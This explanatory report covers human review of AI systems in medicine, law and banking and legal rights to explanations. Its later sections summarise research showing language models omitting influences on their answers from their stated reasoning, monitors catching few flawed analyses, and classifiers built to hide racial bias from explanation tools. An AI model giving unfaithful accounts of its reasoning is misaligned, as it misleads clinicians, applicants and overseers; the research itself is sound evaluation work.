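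The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a smaller study that found a similar result with an unbiased model. In that study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw an overlay, though the further gain was not statistically significant. Both studies used highlighted images, and a written explanation that a doctor can check against the record might help more.

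### Lawyers and bank staff

There are few comparable trials of lawyers and bank staff. In 2025, Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students do six legal tasks with and without AI. The students usually worked faster with AI and often better, but their work with OpenAI's o1-preview contained more invented material, which they had evidently failed to remove. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial did not measure what share of errors the students caught. Court filings with fabricated citations show that practising lawyers miss such errors too, though nobody knows how many they catch.

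In experiments that Green and Yiling Chen published in 2019, members of the public predicted loan defaults with the help of a risk score. The participants couldn't reliably judge the score's accuracy or their own. They were not loan officers, who have training and see the results of past loans. In *Another potential AI problem*, Crosman (2026) reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about staff who stop noticing mistakes because the model is usually right.

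Until someone runs such trials, the medical results are the best guide, but they need adjusting for how hard the output is to verify. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to verify. A lawyer can look up a quoted judgment in a minute, so lawyers will probably catch misquotations more often than radiologists catch wrong ratings. It is much harder to notice that a summary of 400 pages has left out an important letter.

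### When review adds errors

Reviewers sometimes reject correct outputs, so a deployer has to count the errors reviewers add as well as those they remove. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 outputs and wrongly overturn 2% of the correct ones. The table compares two systems. Reviewers catch a smaller share of the better system's errors because those errors are rarer and probably less obvious.

| | System with 5% errors | System with 1% errors |
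|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs before review | 50 | 10 |
| Share of errors caught | 60% | 30% |
| Errors removed | 30 | 3 |
| Errors added | 19 | about 20 |
| Wrong outputs after review | 39 | about 27 |

Review improves the weaker system and nearly triples the errors of the better one. If *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers correct and *f* the share of right outputs they spoil, review reduces errors only when

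*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*, or *e* > *f* / (*c* + *f*)

If reviewers spoil 2% of correct outputs (*f* = 2%) and catch 60% of errors, review is worthwhile only when the system is wrong more than 3.2% of the time. If they catch 30% of errors, that threshold rises to 6.25%. At the 30% catch rate, reviewing the better system is worthwhile only if reviewers spoil fewer than about 3 in 1,000 correct outputs.

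The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If reviewers remove 3 wrong doses and add 20 harmless delays, the hospital may still want the review. For the better system, the review breaks even when each error removed is about seven times as serious as each error added. A hospital can also make wrong overrides less harmful by having the reviewer's objection trigger a second check instead of immediately replacing the output.

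Few deployers know their own values of *c* and *f*, and they can't calculate either without the kind of record described above. Trials with planted errors measure something close to *c*, but almost nobody reports *f*.

### Reviewing a system that is more accurate than the reviewer

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that asks for information, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as the results come in. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult simulated cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians working alone found it in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. The article also reports that the system scored 80% on more typical emergency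 cases and physicians scored 47%.

Suppose the system diagnosed 1,000 emergency cases like these and got 800 right, and physicians then reviewed its diagnoses. If they always substituted their own opinion, they would be right in about 470 cases. If they intervened selectively, they could improve on the system's results, but only if the percentage of wrong diagnoses they corrected was more than four times the percentage of right ones they changed. For example, if they changed 5% of the right diagnoses, which is 40 cases, they would have to correct more than 40 of the 200 wrong ones. Correcting a diagnosis requires finding the right one as well as suspecting that the system's is wrong.

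A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can still catch its errors when an answer is easier to check than to produce, as with a sum or a quotation, or when the reviewer knows something the system doesn't. A physician at the bedside may notice that a patient looks much sicker than the chart suggests, or learn from a relative about a drug missing from the record. Microsoft's comparison of physicians with an AI system could not measure the benefit of this extra knowledge, because both worked from the same simulated cases. It also left out specialist teams and did not test whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a hospital study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

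Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* describes a test of o1-preview, an older model, on real records from 76 emergency cases at a Boston hospital. According to Hoodline (2026), when the patients had just arrived, the model gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in about 67% of cases, compared with about 55% and 50% for two physicians. The gap narrowed as the charts came to include more information.

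Doctors can also fail to benefit from a better system by trusting it too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Those with access to a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points above the unaided group. The physicians needed to know when the model was likely to be right. Warning them about automation bias would not have helped, and might have made them ignore more good advice.

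### Loss of skill

Reviewers who work with a system every day may get worse at the task they are supposed to check. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced AI to point out growths on screen but still performed some colonoscopies without it. They compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

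This was an observational study, so the cause is uncertain. The two periods involved different patients, and the centres performed many more colonoscopies in the later one, which may have left doctors more hurried. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill, so the doctors may have kept their ability but become less attentive when the familiar markers were missing. Either way, patients examined without the AI, for example during an outage, would be worse off.

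If a reviewer loses skill over time, *c* falls even if the system doesn't change. The risk may be greater for trainees, who could spend years approving drafts without learning to write one. A deployer can have staff do some cases unaided, but if the system is better than they are, those cases will on average get worse decisions. Practising on old cases with known answers avoids this problem and shows whether performance is declining.

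### Doubts among financial regulators

Banks and insurers now also have to work out how to review agents. If an agent handles 200 supplier queries a day and takes 30 actions on each, approving every action at 20 seconds apiece would take 33 hours of staff time a day. Reviewing only the finished tasks would take less time, but some payments and emails would already have gone out.

The Bank of England (2026) published a summary of three meetings held with regulated firms in late 2025. Participants said that agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted risk management to put more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on the outcomes a whole system can produce. Firms have an interest in cheaper controls, but Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports similar doubts among the authorities. Executives at the Bank of England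 and the Financial Stability Board suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop.

Holding a senior manager accountable gives them a reason to make the controls work, but a person, a rule engine or a daily comparison of totals still has to catch a wrong payment.

Programmers started using agents early, so software development offers a preview of how other professions might oversee them. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, and found that they settled for "efficient, not perfect, oversight". Some took passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, because the code was hard to review. The developers also did much of their oversight before the agent started, by restricting what it could do and planning the work with it. A bank that copies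 them needs equally good automatic tests, which are easier to write for payments than for investment advice.

### A division of work that succeeded

Breast cancer screening shows that people and a learned system can share a task well if someone designs and tests the arrangement. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI system scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. In the AI group, one radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

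Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group but found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. False alarms occurred in 1.5% of women in the AI group and 1.4% in the standard group. The extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted cancers that came to light between screenings. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to results published in 2026. The difference could be due to chance, but the results make it unlikely that AI raised the rate by more than about 18%.

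Dratsch's radiologists did badly with AI advice on the same kind of image. The main difference is probably that the advice they received was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, whereas MASAI used a capable system. In MASAI, the score also mostly directed the radiologists' effort, and they had to reach their own verdict. The trial provided evidence that this particular form of oversight works, which is what Green asks for. It covered one country's screening programme and one AI product, so a hospital elsewhere would have to check that its own radiologists and system perform as well.

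### Comparing the remedies

MASAI combined selective review with second readers. The table applies several such arrangements to the two systems in the earlier example. As before, reviewers wrongly change 2% of the correct outputs they read. The table also assumes that the 200 riskiest outputs contain 70% of the errors and that one reviewer's mistakes don't make another's more likely.

| Arrangement | Outputs read | Errors left, from 50 | Errors left, from 10 |
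|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| One reviewer reads everything | 1,000 | 39 | 27 |
| One reviewer reads the 200 riskiest | 200 | 32 | 12 |
| Two reviewers, either can overturn | 2,000 | 46 | 44 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to overturn | 2,000 | 32 | 9 |
| Two reviewers, a third settles disagreements | about 2,050 | 19 | 9 |

For both systems, reviewing 200 of the 1,000 outputs works better than reviewing all of them, because reviewers have fewer chances to change a correct output to a wrong one. They would also have more time for each output, which should raise the share of errors they catch. But they miss any errors in the other 800. Selective review depends on a signal that identifies risky outputs, and the model's confidence can mislead because a model can be confident and wrong, so the deployer should also review a random sample of the rest.

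Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the physicians saw the benchmark figure and the ratings together, the effects of the two can't be separated. If all three rating models shared ChatGPT's mistake, the light would be green on a wrong answer, which could be worse than no light.

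Adding a second reader can do harm if either reader alone can overturn an output, because each will change some right answers to wrong ones. A second reader helps when both must agree to make a change, and helps the weaker system most when a third person settles disagreements. This takes about ten times as much reading as selective review. The benefit will be smaller in practice than in the table, because two reviewers with the same training who see the same persuasive draft will often miss the same error.

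Reviewers can limit the system's influence on their judgment by writing down their own diagnosis or credit decision before seeing the system's. In 2022, Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The method therefore suits a system that is no better than its reviewers. If the system is much better, the method may lead them to reject good advice. It is also impractical for long documents, because a lawyer who has already drafted a whole contract doesn't need the tool's draft.

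Seeded errors are known mistakes that the deployer mixes in with the real outputs. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. If a law firm seeds 100 errors over a few months and its lawyers catch 60, it can estimate their catch rate at 60%, give or take about ten points. Seeding also makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers alert. The firm can also mix in outputs it has confirmed are correct, to measure how often reviewers wrongly override them. The seeded errors have to resemble the system's real mistakes. If they are only typing errors, the firm will only measure how well its lawyers spot typing errors. A separate program must also remove every seeded error that a reviewer misses before the document goes to a client.

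## Giving reasons for a decision the system influenced

An applicant who asks why a bank refused them a loan may be asking one of three questions. The first is how the scoring system works in general, such as which facts it considers and how much each usually counts. The second is what drove their own score. The Financial Stability Board calls these global and local explainability. The third is why the refusal is justified, meaning why a responsible lender should turn down someone in their position. That depends on lending policy, law and judgement, so analysing the model alone cannot settle it.

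An accurate account of what drove an output may reveal a bad reason. In the pneumonia model described earlier, asthma lowered the predicted risk. Reporting this would have explained the prediction correctly, but it would not have justified sending a patient with asthma home. A loan officer may also refuse a loan for a good reason that has nothing to do with the score.

Staff can see from a scorecard what drove a score, but for an opaque model they need a post-hoc explanation, an account that a separate method or the model itself produces afterwards. It is faithful to the extent that it reports what actually produced the output. Readers can easily judge whether an explanation is plausible but usually can't tell whether it is faithful.

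### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for an output. The best-known version uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. It adds the inputs one at a time, notes how much the score changes as each arrives, and averages the changes over every possible order. With *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

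φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum covers every group *S* of the other inputs, |*S*| is the number of inputs in the group, and *v*(*S*) is the score when the model knows only those inputs. The shares add up to the difference between the person's score and the score the model gives when it knows nothing about them.

Thirty inputs have more than a billion combinations, so software usually tests a sample of them or uses shortcuts that suit a particular kind of model. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a common program for this. Most models can't run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other people's records. The result depends on whose records the bank supplies.

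LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, makes many altered copies of a case and runs the model on them. It then fits a weighted sum of the case's features to the model's outputs, giving more influence to the copies most like the original. The weights on the features serve as the explanation.

Suppose a bank's fraud model adds 10 to a customer's risk score only when two flags are both present, a new device and a foreign address. One customer has both. A method that adds the flags in sequence, device first, credits 0 to the device and 10 to the address, because the score rises only when the second flag is added. Shapley's formula averages the two possible orders and credits 5 to each. A method that measures how much the score falls when one flag is removed credits 10 to each, because removing either one removes all 10.

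All three results are correct, but they measure different things. The Shapley values divide the 10 points evenly between flags that contributed equally. Removing one flag shows what would happen without it. The sequence shows what each flag adds to those already present. The table compares this model with another that adds 10 when *either* flag is present.

| Method | Both flags needed | Either flag enough |
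|---|---|---|
| Adding them in sequence | 0, then 10 | 10, then 0 |
| Shapley values | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Removing one flag | 10 for each | 0 for each |
| LIME, all copies count equally | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| LIME, each changed flag cuts a copy's weight to a quarter | 8 and 8 | 2 and 2 |

The Shapley values are the same for both models, but what the customer must do to lower the score differs. Clearing one flag lowers it by 10 under the first model, while the second requires clearing both. Removing one flag at a time reveals this difference, but makes both flags look irrelevant in the second model. LIME can produce either kind of result, depending on a setting that the customer will never see.

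### Counterfactuals and heat maps

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different outcome. The scorer from the first section approves a loan when 2*a* + *b* is at least 10. If *a* is years in the present job and *b* is savings in thousands of dollars, an applicant with three years and $3,000 scores 9. They would have been approved with another six months in the job or another $1,000 in savings.

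To find a counterfactual, software looks for the smallest change to the application that crosses the threshold, so someone has to decide how a change of six months compares with a change of $1,000. The software should also leave out changes the applicant can't make, such as being younger. Counterfactuals show applicants what they could do next without disclosing the whole model. But they don't show how much each fact counted, and if the bank replaces the model before the applicant returns, the advice may be wrong.

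For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, like the coloured overlays on chest X-rays described earlier. One method calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Others use the activations in the network's later layers.

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested such maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones. The network could no longer recognise anything, so its maps should have changed completely. With some methods they hardly changed, which suggests that those maps mostly traced the outlines in the picture. In 2021, Arun and colleagues tested eight methods on chest X-rays, checking whether the maps found the abnormality, changed when the weights were random, and stayed similar when another network trained for the same task read the same image. Every method failed at least one test.

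### When explanation methods disagree

In 2022, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four datasets, including German loan applications and the criminal records used in many studies of COMPAS. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, how to rank them and whether an input had raised or lowered the output. Data scientists tended to settle such conflicts with rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they knew best.

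The Financial Stability Board advises firms not to rely too heavily on one method and, where appropriate, to combine two or more. Comparing methods can expose an unstable explanation. But two methods may disagree because they measure different things, as with the flags, and then averaging their results would make no sense. A bank should first decide what it wants to know and then use one method for all its cases, because choosing a method for each applicant would let it pick the most presentable reasons every time.

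An organisation can design a model so that explanation tools miss the real reasons for its decisions. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built classifiers that used race to make decisions about real people but ignored it in the artificial records that LIME and SHAP create. These records often combine facts in unrealistic ways, so another classifier could detect them. The explanations then mostly attributed the decisions to harmless inputs.

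When a model is hard to explain, the Financial Stability Board suggests compensating controls, such as narrower permitted uses, more extensive testing and comparison with a rival model. If these don't reduce the risk enough, it tells firms to consider a more explainable system or one without AI, even if the replacement performs worse. Such controls can make wrong refusals rarer, but they don't reveal why an applicant was rejected.

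### A language model's account of its own reasoning

A language model can explain its answers. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. These steps often improve the answer, and a reader can check them for mistakes. But the model produces them by the same process as any other text, and that process doesn't require them to match the computation behind the answer.

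*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, as it added 36 and 59. The model combined an approximate sum with a remembered pattern. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, its explanation was the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one.

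Barez and colleagues also examined 1,000 research papers from 2024 and 2025 that used chains of thought. In 21.7% of them, a central method or safety claim depended on the written reasoning being faithful. Among the 35 medical papers, the share was 40%.

Turpin and colleagues provided early evidence against faithfulness in 2023. They rearranged the answer options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position on the next question even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' written reasoning never mentioned the pattern. Newer models largely lack this weakness. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with medical questions on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the models wrongly chose the favoured position in only 1–2% of cases.

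Models still often fail to mention hints that influenced their answers. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added the supposed answer to a prompt as a hint and looked for cases where it had influenced the model. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, according to Barez and colleagues. Afolabi and colleagues found that when a hint named the wrong option, the three models they tested chose that option in 74–85% of cases. Claude acknowledged the hint in about half of its explanations, and the other two almost never did.

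Afolabi and colleagues also had the models answer again with one step of their stated reasoning blanked out. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. They take this as a sign that the models often didn't use the steps to reach the answer, but it is weak evidence by itself. If either of two findings is enough for a diagnosis, blanking out one will leave the answer unchanged, as with the fraud model that needs only one flag.

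### What clinicians can see of the reasoning

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared reasoning traces with the answers users see. They added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions, either a false clinical claim supporting a wrong option or a bare assertion that the option was correct. The last two columns of the table come from a subset of 1,153 questions.

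| Model | Chose the wrong option after a false claim | Chose it after a bare assertion | Answer didn't mention the claim | Answer didn't mention the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The bare assertion misled the models more often, and their answers mentioned it less often. The reasoning traces mentioned the misleading sentence far more often than the answers did, omitting it in only 2–19% of cases. But the companies behind the leading models don't show users the full trace. A clinician using a commercial product may therefore see only the answer, which is less likely to disclose the influence.

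Linzmayer and Elhadad also tested whether another language model could spot the misled answers. It caught 78% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the others when it had an open model's full trace and guidance on what to look for. It caught at most 32% when it had only the visible answer. OpenAI has released newer models than GPT-5.4, and they may resist or disclose such influences more often. A hospital can run the same test on its own product by planting a false statement in a set of records.

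Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed clinical details in the questions and checked whether the models' reasoning reflected the changes. For example, when they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", Llama 3.1 8B still wrote about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across the 11 models whose reasoning was visible, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change in 72.9% of cases.

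That figure is easy to misread because the models were usually right to keep their original answers. Two clinicians checked 197 of the altered questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. Sound reasoning may also leave out a detail that doesn't matter. The stronger evidence is that corrupting the written reasoning didn't change accuracy, and neither did asking for no reasoning. Most of the models were small and old, so the rate is weak evidence about current commercial products.

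### Does an unmentioned influence make the reasoning unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. Any short text has to leave out most of a large computation. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test were faithful according to other tests. When given more computation, models also mentioned hints far more often, in up to 90% of cases in some settings.

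Linzmayer and Elhadad found some support for this view. They took 40 traces in which DeepSeek-R1 14B had chosen the wrong option without mentioning the misleading sentence in the question. They cut each trace at various points, attached the first part to the same question without that sentence, and had the model finish. The model still tended towards the wrong option, so the written reasoning carried the sentence's influence. When the misleading sentence was a false claim, the model usually became at least 50% likely to choose the wrong option once about a third of the trace was included. When it was a bare assertion, this took nearly three quarters of the trace.

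The distinction matters for research, but it is little help to a professional who has to pass on the reasons. A medical explanation that leaves out the sentence that changed the diagnosis will mislead its reader, even if every step it includes had some effect on the diagnosis.

A reviewer could also miss mistakes even if the system's reasoning were faithful. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave a panel of three OpenAI models another model's analysis of computer code, with its reasoning and a reference answer. Across three sets of analyses, the panel caught only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones. The task was possible, since an expert with the same material agreed moderately well with the original human reviewers.

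*Position* (2026), a paper on training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes how deployers can test stated reasons by changing the facts. If a model's explanation for a loan refusal is a high debt ratio, the tester lowers the ratio and runs the case again. If the result stays the same, the stated reason may be false, though another fact may also have been enough for a refusal. The tester should also change facts that the explanation didn't mention, such as the applicant's address. If this changes the result, the explanation left something out. Developers could also use these comparisons to train models to give more faithful explanations.

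### The dispute over explanations in medicine

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that doctors should not rely on current explanation methods for decisions about individual patients. For example, a saliency map might highlight part of a lung on an X-ray that the model has labelled as pneumonia. The doctor sees cloudiness in that area and is likely to assume the model used it, because that would make medical sense. But the model may have responded to the edge of the heart or to a texture produced by the scanner, and the map would look the same.

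An explanation is itself an output that can be wrong, and usually no one has measured how often it is. Much like London, Ghassemi and her colleagues therefore wanted hospitals to rely on thorough testing in varied settings. They still thought explanations were useful for finding faults and auditing models, because developers can look for patterns across many cases.

One reply, in line with Rudin's case for readable models, is that these criticisms apply only to post-hoc explanations. In 2022, Amann and colleagues argued that the value of explanations depends on the task, the user and the system's role. They examined a tool that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. In an earlier randomised trial, the tool recognised more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, yet its alerts did not significantly improve their performance. An explanation might persuade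 a dispatcher to act on an alert, but the trial didn't test this. The dispatcher also has only seconds to consider an explanation.

The evidence is better for using explanations to find faults. Also in 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used saliency maps and other methods to study models that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The models relied partly on text markers and the patient's position, which differed between the hospitals that supplied the images. This explained why the models did worse at new hospitals.

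For individual decisions, Ghassemi's argument has held up well. The JAMA trial described earlier found that saliency maps did little to protect clinicians from biased models, and the research on language models suggests that written reasons have a similar weakness. But test results can't meet every need for an explanation. Even when a system is right 95% of the time, the people it gets wrong are owed an explanation, because they can't challenge a decision without knowing what it was based on.

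### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or tell them they can ask for the reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must include every principal reason, though more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. It does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against them. For example, "length of residence" is enough. A lender that scored the age of the applicant's car must say so, even if the connection with repayment is obscure.

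This is a duty to report what drove the decision, not to justify it. The commentary lets lenders find the principal reasons in several ways. They can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose the applicant with three years in a job and $3,000 in savings applies to a lender with these averages:

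| Compared with | Average years in job | Average savings | Points lost on job | Points lost on savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who just passed | 3 | $4,200 | 0 | 1.2 |
| All applicants | 5 | $3,500 | 4 | 0.5 |

The main reason for the refusal is savings under the first method and time in the job under the second. The commentary allows either method, so one refusal can have two accurate explanations even with a simple scorecard.

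Both methods assume that each factor contributes points independently of the others, which isn't true of a model that responds to combinations of factors. The commentary also allows other methods that give substantially similar results, but it gives no test for similarity. Naming both flags is the safe course here, because removing either one would have removed all 10 points.

The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reports that the first, Circular 2022-03, barred lenders from using complex algorithms that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In the second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the bureau told lenders not to rely on the reasons in its sample forms when those reasons were inaccurate.

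The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. Mondaq's *CFPB Rescinds 67 Guidance Documents* quotes the notice, which withdrew even guidance that was not unlawful in itself and allowed its reinstatement only if the guidance was necessary and reduced compliance burdens.

The withdrawals did not change the regulation or its commentary, so lenders still have to give accurate reasons. The bureau amended Regulation B in 2026, but Goodwin Procter's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026) describes changes to other matters, such as liability for policies that have unequal effects. The changes took effect on July 21, according to NASCUS's *CFPB Rule Summaries*. Liput's trade column *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) mentions a new Circular 2026-03 on AI and reasons for refusal. The column's description of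 it closely resembles the withdrawn 2022 circular, so lenders should look for Circular 2026-03 itself before citing it.

States are adding duties of their own. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from January 1, 2027, banks must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers. They must also show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state's rules cover those activities too. The data can help a customer find a wrong income figure, but it doesn't show which item led to the refusal.

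A bank that uses a language model to assess applications could violate Regulation B if it copies the model's stated reasons into its refusal letters. In many of the tests above, explanations of this kind left out a decisive influence. That omission could by itself break the rule, which requires the lender to disclose every principal reason. The warning sign is an applicant who is refused again after fixing the stated problem and changing nothing else.

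### Rights to an explanation in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. People subject to such decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, it was unclear whether these rules covered a company that only calculates a score for someone else to use.

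The EU Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 on a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a loan to a woman with a poor SCHUFA score, and the agency would explain its method only in general terms. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it.

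In February 2025, the Court decided what such an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. Saying how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

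Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer of a high-risk system. A person has this right if a decision based on the system has a legal or similarly significant effect on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rule, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it can apply when a loan officer makes the final choice.

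The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act has large gaps in medicine. It covers only uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, emergency triage and help for judges. Most diagnostic tools count as high-risk under the separate rules for medical devices, so patients diagnosed with them don't get this right. The right also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026, but most of the rules for high-risk systems now start in December 2027, and it is uncertain whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before then.

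### What patients and litigants are owed

A doctor needs a patient's informed consent for treatment. The UK Supreme Court held in *Montgomery* (2015) that doctors must tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor should know that this patient would. Many US states apply a similar test, while others base the duty on what doctors customarily disclose.

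These rules concern the treatment, so they don't clearly require a doctor to mention every tool that contributed to the advice. The legal scholar Glenn Cohen concluded in 2020 that US doctrine would usually not require doctors to disclose their use of AI. Some legislatures have since required disclosure. Since September 2025, for example, Texas has required practitioners to tell patients when they use AI in diagnosis. This disclosure lets patients ask about the AI's role, but it doesn't explain the diagnosis.

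Judges have to give reasons for their rulings. In England, the Court of Appeal held in 2002 that a judgment need not deal with every argument, but must enable the parties and any appeal court to see why the judge decided as they did. The Wisconsin Supreme Court applied a similar idea to a learned system in *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the defendant objected that he couldn't examine how COMPAS had calculated his risk score. The court allowed judges to consider the score but not to treat it as decisive, and required them to state other factors that independently supported the sentence.

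US government agencies must give reasons too. Caputo (2026) explains in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that records and stated reasons let courts review technical decisions without reproducing the agency's expertise. Courts often ask only whether the agency's reasoning is plausible, which is a weak test if a language model can write a plausible case for either side in seconds. A separate rule from a 1943 case helps a little by limiting courts to the grounds the agency gave when it decided, so its lawyers can't defend the decision later with a better reason.

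### When a professional's own justification is enough

A professional who can't explain a system's output may still be able to defend the decision. For example, a doctor may not know why a model suggested heart failure but can point to the patient's swollen legs, breathlessness and blood test results. Whether this meets a legal duty depends on which of the three questions the duty covers.

| Duty | What the person is owed | Is the professional's own justification enough? |
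|---|---|---|
| US credit notice | the principal factors the lender actually scored or reviewed | only if the score played no part in the refusal |
| GDPR right to information | the procedure and principles actually applied to their data | no |
| Article 86 of the AI Act | the system's role and the main elements of the decision | in part, because the deployer must also explain the system's role |
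| Informed consent | material risks and reasonable alternatives | usually |
| A judge's reasons | grounds that the parties can follow and challenge | yes, if they are the grounds on which the judge decided |

Under the CFPB's commentary on decisions that combine a score with a loan officer's judgment, the reasons given must come from the score if the score caused the refusal. If the score was borderline and the officer then refused the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's assessment. An officer who finds another sound reason still can't substitute it for the factors that produced the low score.

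A doctor seeking informed consent sometimes can't justify a recommendation independently of the system, because the system detects something no doctor can see. An honest explanation would then rely on how the system performed in testing. The doctor might say that the scan looks normal to specialists, but that the system rates the risk of cancer as high, and that 30 of every 100 patients with that rating turned out to have cancer. The patient can use that to decide whether to have a biopsy. The equivalent figure wouldn't be enough for a rejected borrower, because US law entitles borrowers to the factors in their own case.

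A justification may also be less independent than it appears. Someone who has seen the system's answer can usually find facts that support it, and a language model can supply a well-written argument. An appeal court can check whether a judge's stated grounds support the ruling, but it cannot tell whether the judge would have thought of those grounds without the system.

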